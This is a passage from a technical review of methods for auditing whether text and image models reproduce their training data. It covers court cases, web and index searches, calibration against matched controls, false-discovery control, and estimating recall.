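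The test is also slow, taking two to five minutes per function, and was inconclusive for about 10% of functions. A faster option is to ask a language model whether two functions do the same thing. The model found 68% of the functional matches, with a false positive rate of 1%. If 200 of 10,000 functions were matches, it would find 136 of them and wrongly flag 98 others, so an auditor could use it to choose which functions to run the test on.

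### What a textual match proves

Liu and colleagues question whether reproducing a text shows that a model trained on it. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to about 40% of them, depending on its size.

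When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the share fell to about 1%, and most of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The passages that survived the exact deletions alone had included famous quotations. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a random handful of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with another model, OLMo 2 1B. Many of the texts that model had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to exist in many slightly different versions.

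Cooper and colleagues reply in a July 2026 paper that near-duplicates contaminated the experiment. The new model had seen the content of those passages, if not the exact wording, so its completions don't show that models reproduce text they never saw. They would treat a passage as part of the training data if the data contains any sufficiently similar version. They decide whether a match indicates memorization by comparing it with matched controls that the model can't have seen, as they did for *The Da Vinci Code*.

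In one extreme example, a chatbot version of OLMo 2 was asked to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It reproduced both groups at the same rate, so the matches, though perfect, could not show whether it had memorized the training passages.

Controls can also be contaminated. For *The Hunger Games*, the researchers' control was a recent novel from the same series, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They had to remove such quotations before using the novel as a baseline.

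The two groups disagree mainly about what to conclude from the evidence. Liu and colleagues' own search supports the explanation that near-duplicates were responsible, and they report no sign that the model invented any of the surviving passages independently. Cooper and colleagues seem right that controls can establish whether a model has memorized a text. Controls also address the Roman numerals, since a model would continue an unseen list as easily as one it had seen.

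But controls don't show which copy the model learned from. A passage from a novel may also appear in reviews, on fan sites and in pirated editions. *Near-Duplicate Families* tests this by keeping near-duplicates of a passage in the training data while adding or removing the passage itself. For text, it was only partly possible to tell whether the exact passage was in the training data, and for images the result was close to chance. This matters much more if a rights holder has to prove that a developer used a particular file than if the complaint is that the model reproduces the work.

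### Matched outputs in court

The clearest ruling on matched text so far is *GEMA v OpenAI*, a November 2025 Munich decision on song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had obtained the lyrics of nine songs from ChatGPT, some exact and some slightly altered. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court was convinced the model had memorized the lyrics just by comparing them with the response to a simple request, even without knowing the training data. The headnote to the official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), states this as a general principle.

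OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the court rejected this because it considered the lyrics too long and complex for chance to explain the match. That reasoning is sound for the words of a whole song but would be weaker for a short or formulaic passage, where a control would be more useful. The ruling isn't final, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

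In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard research on extracting training data and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which still stores a work, though imperfectly.

American courts have had less evidence of this kind to consider. In two early rulings on training language models, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, both judges noted that the authors who sued had not presented convincing evidence of copied outputs, as Ahmed and colleagues point out.

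The New York Times case involves much more data. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that OpenAI had to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). In these conversations, OpenAI's expert found the 24 verbatim outputs already mentioned. According to PPC Land, OpenAI also said in its brief that the publishers' own experts found similar rates, at most 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group, or about 22 conversations. The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words, so none of the 24 outputs would count as copies under Ahmed and colleagues' 100-word rule.

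A looser definition gives a larger number. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations might support their claim. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, roughly 8 to 50 times the verbatim count.

The logs also show only imperfectly what the model has memorized, because OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, and a filter can hide copies without removing anything from the model. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

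A match can also come from outside the model, because ChatGPT can fetch web pages while answering. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing this feature with training. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training was probably fair use, meaning copying that US law permits without a licence, but that reproducing fetched pages probably isn't. Text comparison gives the same score in both cases, so an auditor has to know whether the model had web access when it produced the output.

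In September 2026, the parties asked for a ruling without a trial, as Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported. By early November, the judge had not decided.

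## Searching the web when the training data are closed

Auditors who can't get a model's training data have to look for copies elsewhere. Even open data can become unavailable. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, could not check their images against LAION, the collection Stable Diffusion was trained on, because it had gone offline. They searched the web instead, assuming that most of the same pictures would still be there. Auditors of text models do the same with search engines or public collections of web text. These searches can find copies but miss many, and the same search may give a different result a year later.

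### How the searches work

Hong and colleagues used TinEye, a reverse image search service. They generated 100 images from each candidate prompt, grouped the ones that looked alike and submitted images from groups of at least 20. A person then checked the results.

Chatbots are a poor substitute for reverse image search. In tests reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, chatbots mostly described the picture in words and searched for that description instead of matching the picture itself. Even the newest ChatGPT model tested correctly identified a picture's origin only about a quarter of the time.

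An auditor can check a text output by cutting it into short passages and entering each one into a search engine, but this is slow. Researchers who checked outputs of OpenAI's GPT-2 this way confirmed about 600 memorized passages.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the check by building their own index. It held nine terabytes of text from four public training collections, mostly web pages. They counted an output as a match if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the index. They chose that length by comparing recent news articles with an older collection. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe.

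With this index, the researchers found 165,628 different 50-token matches in a billion tokens of GPT-2's output. Some of the increase over earlier counts came from searching far more output. But after similar tests on models with open training data, they concluded that the earlier counts were low mainly because nobody could check enough outputs.

The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the text "the ferry left the harbour", the list is:

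1. ferry left the harbour
2. harbour
3. left the harbour
4. the ferry left the harbour
5. the harbour

To look up "the harbour at dawn", the computer finds where the phrase would go in the list, just after the fifth entry. The entry that shares the longest opening with the phrase is always next to that place, so one lookup shows that the longest match is "the harbour". Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so a list with trillions of entries takes only about 40 steps.

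### Looking up outputs in open training data

With an open model, an auditor can search the actual training data. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data behind its OLMo models, built a tool for this that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens on which OLMo 2 32B trained and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. Simon Willison quotes an announcement that it also works with the newer Olmo 3. The tool has four main steps:

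1. Find the longest runs of words in the response that also occur in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the runs made up of the least common words, with longer runs favoured. The number kept is 5% of the response's length in tokens, or 23 runs for a response of 458 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run, choosing at random if there are more.
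4. Merge overlapping runs and rank the documents by how closely they match the prompt and response.

The first step makes a negative result much more informative than it would be in a web search. If the tool finds no match for a sentence, that exact sentence isn't in the training data. But the tool is meant for exploring a response, and its display is a poor basis for counting copies because it breaks a copied page into separate sentences and shows only the most distinctive runs. An auditor who needs a count should query the underlying index directly.

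Access to all the training data doesn't help much if the copy has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. In longer snippets, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other files also contained. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high each ranked the true source, where 100% means the source always came first.

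A match can also point to the wrong source. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of hobbit fan fiction. The model could have learned the phrase there, from another document, or from many documents together. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as the cause of an output.

### How much a text search misses

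Nasr and colleagues checked 494 ChatGPT outputs in two ways. Searching Google by hand, they found 150 of them (30%) somewhere on the web. Their nine-terabyte index contained only 70 (14%). An auditor who relied on the index would therefore have reported less than half as much copying. (Neither figure is a copying rate for ordinary users, because the researchers used prompts designed to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data.)

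The index's incomplete coverage probably explains only part of the gap, because the two checks used different rules. When the researchers searched by hand, they accepted nearly verbatim matches. The index check counted an output as a match only if at least 80% of its tokens fell within exact 50-token matches. A copied passage with a changed word every few lines could therefore count as a match in the manual search but not in the index check, even if the original was in the index.

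The researchers also estimated coverage by shrinking the index. Searching a random 200 gigabytes of it turned up slightly under 20% of the matches found in the full nine terabytes. From how the number of matches grew with index size, they predicted that doubling the full index would add about 20% more, and they concluded that it was already large enough for a nearly tight estimate. That seems too optimistic, because the manual search more than doubled the count. The prediction assumes that any added text would resemble what the index already holds, so it is a poor guide to sources that all four collections lack.

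The kind of text in an index can matter more than the amount. RefinedWeb, at about one terabyte, produced the fewest matches of the four collections, fewer than The Pile, which is less than half its size. Nasr and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's training data were more like The Pile than RefinedWeb.

This complicates comparisons between models, since one model can appear to copy more than another just because its training data resemble the index more closely. The researchers found about 13 times as many distinct copied passages from Mistral 7B as from Falcon 7B, two open models of similar size. They thought differences in coverage could not fully explain such a large gap. The index included part of Falcon's training data, which should have made Falcon's copies easier to find. A gap of 20% or 30% between two closed models would be much harder to interpret.

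The text that models memorize tends to be heavily duplicated, so it is also more likely to appear at least once in another large collection. A web index may therefore cover the text a model copies better than it covers the training data as a whole, which is one reason to use the web as a substitute.

### How much an image search misses

There seems to be no independent test of how often Google Lens, TinEye or a similar service finds the original when an image model has copied a picture. Results from tests on other kinds of pictures vary widely.

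*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) used Google Lens to look for the source videos behind a set of misleading ones. The researchers submitted 16 frames from each video and collected the top ten results for each frame. This gave them up to 160 pages to check per video, but they found the source only 26% of the time. Text searches for the people, places and events shown found the source up to 60% of the time, with at most six candidate videos examined. Google Lens did well when a frame matched a thumbnail or cover image, but search engines don't reliably index a video's other frames. Searches for still images should succeed more often, so the 26% probably underestimates how well Google Lens would work in an audit of pictures.

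News photographs are an easier test because publishers have already put them online. In *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024), reverse image search returned results for about 70% of them. On a second, harder collection, it rarely returned more than the names of people or things it had recognised. *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (2022) compared Baidu, Bing, Google and Yandex and found that abstract images were harder to find than natural ones.

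The best result comes from *Detecting FIMI* (Margaros, Paparrigopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which tested tools for investigating foreign disinformation. Google Images and TinEye identified 100% of the manipulated or recycled images. But the researchers did not keep a record of how many images each percentage was based on, or of the individual results and settings. A score of 100% on five images would be consistent with a true rate as low as 55%, while the same score on 500 images would be strong evidence of a high true rate.

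A search service can find a generated copy only if it has indexed the original and recognises the altered version. If it has indexed 70% of the originals and recognises 80% of the copies whose originals it has indexed, its recall is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. For a closed model, the auditor usually knows neither percentage, so they can't use a search that finds no copies to set a reliable limit on how common copies are.

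### Searches that can't be repeated

Search results change even when the query stays the same. Marshall, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Medical Photographs of Patients Online*, searched Google Images every year from 2019 to 2022 for the titles of 186 medical case reports that contained photographs of patients. In 2022 they found at least one photograph from 142 of the reports (76%). The odds of finding a photograph on a site other than the journal's own hardly changed between 2020 and 2021, but by 2022 they were about 40% lower than in 2020. It isn't clear from the searches whether the websites removed the photographs or Google changed what it indexed or displayed.

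Access restrictions also affect the results. Marshall and colleagues found photographs from 92% of the open-access reports but only 65% of those behind a paywall. An auditor looking for copies of subscription journalism or stock photographs could face a similar problem. Search services also don't have to show everything they find, and outsiders can't see how they rank it. Liu and colleagues note that an engine such as Google may drop results for efficiency or profit.

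The source images for a finished audit can disappear too. MemBench's 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 trigger copies of 151 distinct images, counting pictures that share a layout as one. When Majhi and Bagchi used the benchmark in 2026, they could retrieve only 61 of those images (about 40%). Those 61 covered 1,826 of the prompts, leaving 1,174 with no original to compare against. They don't explain the loss, but many of the images were product photographs, which shops tend to take down when they stop selling the product.

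The missing images leave the copying rate for the whole benchmark very uncertain. In Majhi and Bagchi's main test, 36 of the 61 images (59%) showed statistically reliable copying. The share for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from about 24%, if none of the 90 missing images would have shown such copying, to about 83%, if all of them would have. These figures are approximate because the two studies may count images with a shared layout differently. The surviving images also had more than twice as many prompts each as the missing ones, so they may not be typical.

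For Stable Diffusion 2, Majhi and Bagchi could still download a source for 197 of 219 prompts, but they had matched those sources by caption, which they consider weaker evidence than a reverse image search.

The published audit lists the web addresses of the source images but does not include the images, a few of which are portraits. This is understandable, but anyone who repeats the audit will need those links to still work.

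### What a hit or a miss shows

A hit shows that something similar was on the web on the day of the search. A long or detailed enough match also makes coincidence unlikely. But a hit doesn't show which copy the model learned from, and there can be many copies of a template. Hong and colleagues often found more than 100 pictures online with the same layout in different colours.

A page found by searching the web may be newer than the model. Hong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion reproduced pictures of shirts and rugs that were on sale at the time of their search. They could not have learned from the training data alone that the products were still on sale, which matters to a seller. But a shop page that is live today doesn't show that its photograph existed when the model was trained. The match could even be one of the model's own outputs, posted online. To rule this out, the auditor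 needs a copy made before the model was trained, such as one in a web archive. Even an older copy shows only that the developer could have used the picture.

A search that finds no match is harder to interpret. The output may be new, with no original to find. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misleading images examined by fact-checkers, makes this point about AI-generated pictures in general. But it is also possible that the service never indexed the source, that the source has since disappeared, or that the copy was too different for the service to recognise. Searching with several services reduces the risk that the source was not indexed, though all of them may miss a picture that was never on a public page.

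Web searches are much better at supporting a claim that a model copied a particular work than a claim that it copies rarely. One well-dated match may be enough to show that the model copied a work, but to show that copying is rare, the auditor has to know how many copies the search would have missed.

### What to record

A search may not be repeatable, so for every search, including those that find nothing, the auditor should record the date, the service, and the exact image or text submitted, and save a copy of the results. For each match, the auditor should also save the page, the matching item, and any evidence of when the item first appeared. A link alone isn't enough, as the loss of MemBench's images shows.

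Marshall and colleagues set a good example. They searched through Tor, a browser that hides the user's location and search history, to reduce the effect of Google's personalisation. They saved every page of results as a dated PDF and marked the matching photographs on it, and a second person verified the findings. Anyone who doubts a match can look at the page as it appeared that day, even if Google no longer shows it.

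## Setting the threshold and measuring false matches

With any matcher, an auditor has to decide how high a score counts as a match. When copies are rare, a threshold that wrongly flags one output in a thousand can produce almost entirely false matches. A borrowed threshold gives little idea of how often false matches will occur. Running the same test on items the model can't have copied gives a better-founded estimate, but it doesn't show how many real copies the audit misses.

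### Rare copies and false flags

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, 100 of which are real copies, and a matcher with 80% recall finds 80 of them. Precision then depends on the false-positive rate, the share of the other 999,900 outputs that the matcher flags by mistake.

| False-positive rate per output | False flags | Real copies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
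| 0.01% | about 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 80 | 89% |

In the top row, the matcher is right about 99.9% of the innocent outputs, yet 93% of its flags are wrong. In general,

precision = r × c / (r × c + f × (1 − c))

where r is the recall, c is the share of outputs that are copies and f is the false-positive rate. Precision drops below half once f exceeds roughly r × c, which is 0.008% here. Whether a given false-positive rate is good enough therefore depends on how common copies are. On a set of trigger prompts that produce copies half the time, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give a precision above 99%.

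These rates are per output, and the rate per comparison has to be far lower. If each comparison independently has a chance q of a false match, an output compared with n unrelated items has a chance of 1 − (1 − q)^n of being flagged, which is about n × q when n × q is small. The next table uses the same million outputs and a reference set of 100 million items.

| False-match rate per comparison | Outputs falsely flagged | Precision |
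|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 9.5% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.001% | 89% |

Plain product photographs tend to match one another, so real comparisons aren't independent, and the false matches may fall on fewer outputs than the formula predicts. It is safer to run the whole search on outputs known not to be copies and count how many it flags than to rely on a rate measured on random pairs. Even then, showing that the false-flag rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 such outputs with none flagged.

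### Testing against matched controls

Audits of image models have often used a score of 0.5 on SSCD as the threshold, but a threshold chosen on one kind of image can fail badly on another, as it did with brain scans. An auditor can instead set the threshold from matched controls:

1. Choose controls in the same way as the items under test, so that they have the same source, format and length.
2. Prompt the model in the same way for every item, and compute the same score.
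3. Rank the suspected copy's score among the controls' scores.
4. Convert the rank into a p-value.

With N controls, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose a suspected copy scores 0.41, and 2 of 99 controls score 0.41 or more. The p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03, where the added 1s count the suspected copy itself. If the model had not copied the item, its score would be like one more control score, equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top three 3% of the time. This reasoning works for any distribution of scores.

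The chance that an item isn't a copy depends partly on how rare copies are, just as precision does, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that this chance is 3%. With N controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), so 99 controls can't support a false-positive rate below 1%.

The false-positive rate also depends on which controls happen to be drawn. In their study of text, Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 controls and a target rate of 0.1%, so a passage had to score above the fifth-highest control. Another 5,000 controls would have had a different fifth-highest score. They calculate that the true false-positive rate averages 0.1% over many such draws, but is above 0.1% in 44% of them. In 95% of draws it lies between about 0.03% and 0.2%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that the standard guarantee may be too weak for somebody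 who has only one set of controls. They offer stricter p-values that hold for, say, 95% of possible control sets but detect fewer real cases.

### Testing many items at once

An auditor who tests 1,000 innocent items and accepts every p-value up to 0.05 will get about 50 false matches. To prevent this, the auditor can control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of selected items that are false. Keeping it at 5% amounts to aiming for an average precision of at least 95%. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

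1. Sort the p-values of the m items from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a cutoff of k × q / m, where q is the false-discovery rate the auditor will accept.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its cutoff, and select the k items with the smallest p-values.

With ten items and q at 5%, the cutoffs are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.031, and the rest are above 0.1. The procedure selects four items. The fifth would have passed a fixed cutoff of 0.05, but it is above its own cutoff of 0.025.

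Using the same set of controls for every item makes the p-values dependent, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. If the controls happen to score low, every suspected copy looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false-discovery rate on average. But Fisher's method, a common way of combining p-values to test whether anything in a batch is unusual, can raise too many false alarms. With three times as many test items as controls, it raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time at a nominal 5% error rate. An auditor testing whether the model copied anything on a list could easily make this mistake.

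Avoiding even one false match is a stricter aim and takes far more controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that holding the chance of any false match to 0.1% across 5,000 passages would take about five million controls. Limiting the false-discovery rate takes fewer, but still many when copies are rare. To select 84 of the million outputs in the opening example at a 5% rate, the auditor would need p-values of 0.0000042 or less, which would require about 240,000 controls. The method is much more practical for a short list of suspected copies.

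### A calibrated audit of Stable Diffusion

Majhi and Bagchi used this method in their audit of 61 MemBench images. They scored each image by the median SSCD similarity between the original and Stable Diffusion 1.4's outputs. For controls, they took 300 captions of heavily duplicated training images that the model had not memorized and generated 12 pictures from each caption.

At a 5% false-discovery rate, the calibrated test certified 36 of the 61 images as copied. MemBench's own rule, which flags an image if even one output scores above 0.5, flagged 39. The totals are close, but the two methods gave different results for 15 images. MemBench's rule alone flagged nine of these, and the calibrated test alone flagged the other six.

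A fixed threshold can miss images like the six. A typical control scored only 0.057, so the calibrated threshold was about 0.18, far below 0.5. An image whose outputs consistently scored 0.3 would pass the test but never trigger the rule. Most of the nine images were copied only occasionally. When Majhi and Bagchi instead used the highest score among 12 outputs, for images and controls alike, about 46 images passed, including all of the six and about seven of the nine. The maximum is therefore a good score to use as long as the auditor also takes the maximum for the controls.

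In this test, only one of 2,365 control outputs was a false positive, scoring above 0.5 against its own source image. But one false positive in a sample of this size is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.24%. In the example of a million outputs, precision would be 89% at the lower rate and 3% at the higher.

To check their method for false matches, Majhi and Bagchi treated 61 of the controls as suspected copies and calibrated on the other 239. They repeated this with 20,000 random splits and got a false discovery in only 0.01% of them. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't test whether the controls resemble the MemBench images closely enough.

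### Two ways to calibrate badly

Majhi and Bagchi also tried two calibrations that look reasonable and found that both produce too many matches.

Checking whether a caption's outputs resemble the suspected original more than they resemble random images is a poor test for memorization. They usually will, because the caption describes the original. A caption about a red barn produces pictures that look more like the barn photograph it came from than like a random photograph, whether or not the model memorized it. When Majhi and Bagchi ran this test on 2,365 control images, all 596 of its discoveries were false. The test should instead compare how closely the outputs resemble the suspected original with how closely other captions' outputs resemble their own source images.

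The other mistake is to underestimate how much scores vary by chance. An auditor might pool single outputs from many control captions, draw 21 at random, take the median similarity and repeat. But some captions always give pictures fairly close to their source and others never do, and mixing the captions averages out that difference. The pooled medians had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for the medians of single captions. Pooling therefore made the range of scores expected by chance about three times too narrow, so ordinary scores looked exceptional and the number of certified images rose from 36 to 47.

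For the same reason, adding control captions helps more than generating more images from each one. Majhi and Bagchi certified 32 images with 61 control captions and 36 with 300.

### How the ranking of safeguards changed

Majhi and Bagchi also regenerated the pictures, including the controls, under four safeguards against copying and scored the results by both methods. Two insert random words or numbers into the prompt. Another optimizes the prompt's embedding before generation to weaken a known sign of memorization, and the last changes how strongly the model attends to different parts of the prompt.

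| Safeguard | Images flagged by the 0.5 rule | Images certified by the calibrated test | Outputs above 0.5, of 1,811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 36 | 447 |
| Random words | 22 | 11 | 171 |
| Random numbers | 22 | 10 | 181 |
| Embedding optimization, benchmark setting | 21 | 0 | 73 |
| Embedding optimization, stronger setting | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Attention rescaling | 17 | 6 | 114 |

Under the 0.5 rule, embedding optimization at the benchmark setting was barely better than inserting random words and worse than attention rescaling, but it tied for first place under the calibrated test. A developer relying on the 0.5 rule might therefore have chosen the wrong safeguard.

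Calibration probably isn't the main reason for the change, because both settings of embedding optimization also rank ahead of everything else in the last column, which uses no controls. The rule counts an image once whether the model copies it in one output or in all of them, so the count doesn't fall when a safeguard only makes copies less frequent.

The zeros don't mean that copying stopped. At the benchmark setting, the 21 images that the rule still flagged typically had about 8% of their outputs above 0.5. Someone who used such a prompt ten times would have a 57% chance of getting at least one match that close.

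### Passage length and false matches in text

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of them in its training data. The 5,000 control passages came from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

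| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test flags controls, which are passages the model can't have memorized. For 10-token continuations, it is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary predictability, though the comparison can't show which passages those are. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain older text. At one token, the model got 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls right, so a match is almost no evidence of memorization.

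The researchers then used the probability of each continuation as the score, which let them choose the false-positive rate. To hold it to 0.1%, they had to require a probability above 0.95 for 10-token continuations but only above 0.0000089 for 50-token ones, so no single threshold would have worked for both lengths. After they subtracted the 0.1% expected from false positives, the memorized share was 1.06% at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. The longer passages gave more evidence of memorization, even though the model reproduced far fewer of them.

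Short quotations can also cause false matches when the auditor searches for a prompt that produces them. One published method counts a quotation as memorized if a computer can find a prompt shorter than the quotation that makes the model output it. Using a slightly relaxed version, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The model also produced a sentence that Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after its training ended. The prompt for Brunson's sentence contained several words from it.

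### Whether the controls are comparable

All of these error rates are reliable only if the controls score as the suspected copies would have if the model had not memorized them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders usually can't establish this for a commercial model. They discuss membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in the training data, but the objection applies to any test with controls.

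Controls drawn from text written after a model's training cutoff describe new events and may differ from older text in topic or style. A model may predict older text better even if it never saw the passage. The controls would then score too low, the threshold would be too lenient, and the actual false-positive rate would be higher than the stated one.

This is a concern for the 10-token result because OLMo 2's training data probably covers the people and events of 2022 better than those of 2024, so the model could finish a sentence about the earlier ones by drawing on other text about them. If so, guesses could account for more than a quarter of the 10-token matches. The 50-token result is safer because training on other text about a subject seldom lets a model guess 50 tokens in the right order. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept long verbatim extraction as sound evidence, provided the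 prompt doesn't reveal the text.

Controls that contain training text cause the opposite error, an underestimate of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls. At the strictest threshold, removing them raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. The main results include these controls, so their 50-token figures are conservative.

An auditor can reduce the difference in time by testing items from just before the cutoff against controls from just after it. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected a given source much earlier, in which case none of the tested items were in the training data. Developers also sometimes add later material without changing the official cutoff. Some works have no good controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, since he can't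 write new ones to compare them with. They suggest using other mysteries or general English prose as controls and stating that these are only loosely matched.

Zhang and colleagues argue that unpublished drafts are not ideal controls, even though they share the author and subject of the published work. In their thought experiment, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of pages about Harry Potter. The test therefore couldn't distinguish training on the books from training on pages about them.

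Even perfectly matched controls show only how often a test goes wrong across different items for one model. A developer accused of copying a particular book could still argue that a model trained without it might, by chance, have given it the same high score. Checking this would require retraining the model without the book, which is usually too expensive. The argument is much weaker when the evidence is a long verbatim copy than when it is a modest difference in probability.

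In the image audit, Majhi and Bagchi found that, by one of their measures, pictures generated from the control captions were closer to the memorized images than the control images were. The two groups of images therefore differ in some way besides memorization.

This kind of mismatch is unlikely to explain most of the 36 certified images. Their median score was 0.455, while the highest of the 300 controls scored 0.316. The borderline cases are less certain, since the lowest-scoring certified image scored 0.202. A better set of controls might remove a few images from the certified set or add a few others.

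Random selection solves the problem, but someone has to arrange it before training. A developer can set aside a random part of the data as controls. A publisher can plant a canary, a meaningless string to test for later. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If the model wasn't trained on an article, that article's number has only a 1% chance of being among the 1% of possible numbers to which the model assigns the highest probability. A canary can show that the model trained on the article, but not that it will reproduce the text.

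### A valid test that measures the wrong thing

Majhi and Bagchi trained 26 small image models on subsets of a public collection so they could use randomly chosen unused images as controls. For three more models, trained on the full collection, they used its standard test images. They pooled the training and control images, shuffled the "training" and "control" labels at least 199 times, and checked whether the model's outputs favoured the real training images more than those randomly labelled "training".

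The result depended on what the researchers measured. Of the 29 models, 24 copied almost nothing, four copied heavily, and one was borderline and set aside. A test of how often an output's nearest neighbour was a training image gave a positive result for seven of the 24. Those seven had drifted towards their training images, so the results weren't statistical errors, but the drift was overfitting rather than copying. Counting only outputs that were nearly identical to a training image gave no positive results among the 24 and still detected all four heavy copiers. An auditor looking for near-duplicates should therefore count them directly, even if a looser measure comes with a valid p-value.

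### Estimating recall

Calibrating against controls limits false positives but doesn't measure false negatives. Cooper and colleagues say a passage that fails their test may still be memorized in a way their prompt or score doesn't reveal. To find out how many copies the method misses, an auditor needs a set of known copies.

An auditor can build such a set by planting copies among the outputs. Majhi and Bagchi did this with a model that copied nothing, replacing some of its 500 outputs with slightly noisy versions of training images. Their count of near-identical outputs detected copying in all ten trials when ten copies were planted, and in seven of ten when five were. The nearest-neighbour test became reliable only at 50 copies.

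Recall is the share of copies a test finds, which is different from how much copying there must be before the test detects any. To estimate recall, the auditor would plant copies, run the usual search and count how many it flags. If it flagged 80 of 100, recall on copies of that kind would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. The planted copies have to resemble the ones the model makes, so cropped files can't be used to estimate recall on redrawn objects.

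A list of confirmed copies can serve the same purpose. On the 61 MemBench images, recall was about 59% with the median score and about 75% with the maximum. Both figures probably overstate recall. The list contains only copies that could be confirmed by reverse image search, and according to Majhi and Bagchi, SSCD was also used to validate the prompts. Copies that SSCD can't recognise may therefore be missing from the list.

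The remaining option is to have people label a sample of outputs, including ones the matcher didn't flag. This is harder when copies are rare than it was for D-Rep, which uses pairs chosen because they were likely to match. In the example of a million outputs, the matcher misses 20 copies among more than 998,000 unflagged outputs, so a person checking at random would look at about 50,000 outputs for each copy found. If they checked 1,000 and found none, up to 0.3% of the unflagged outputs, or about 3,000, could still be copies, and recall could be as low as 3%.

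Concentrating on outputs that score just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose 2,000 outputs fall in that band, and people check 500 of them and find four copies. The whole band then contains about 16 copies. If 80 copies were already flagged, recall is at most about 80/96, or 83%. It could be lower, because a copy that the matcher fails to recognise at all can score as low as an unrelated picture.

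Once the auditor has an estimate of recall, they can correct the copying rate for both kinds of error:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

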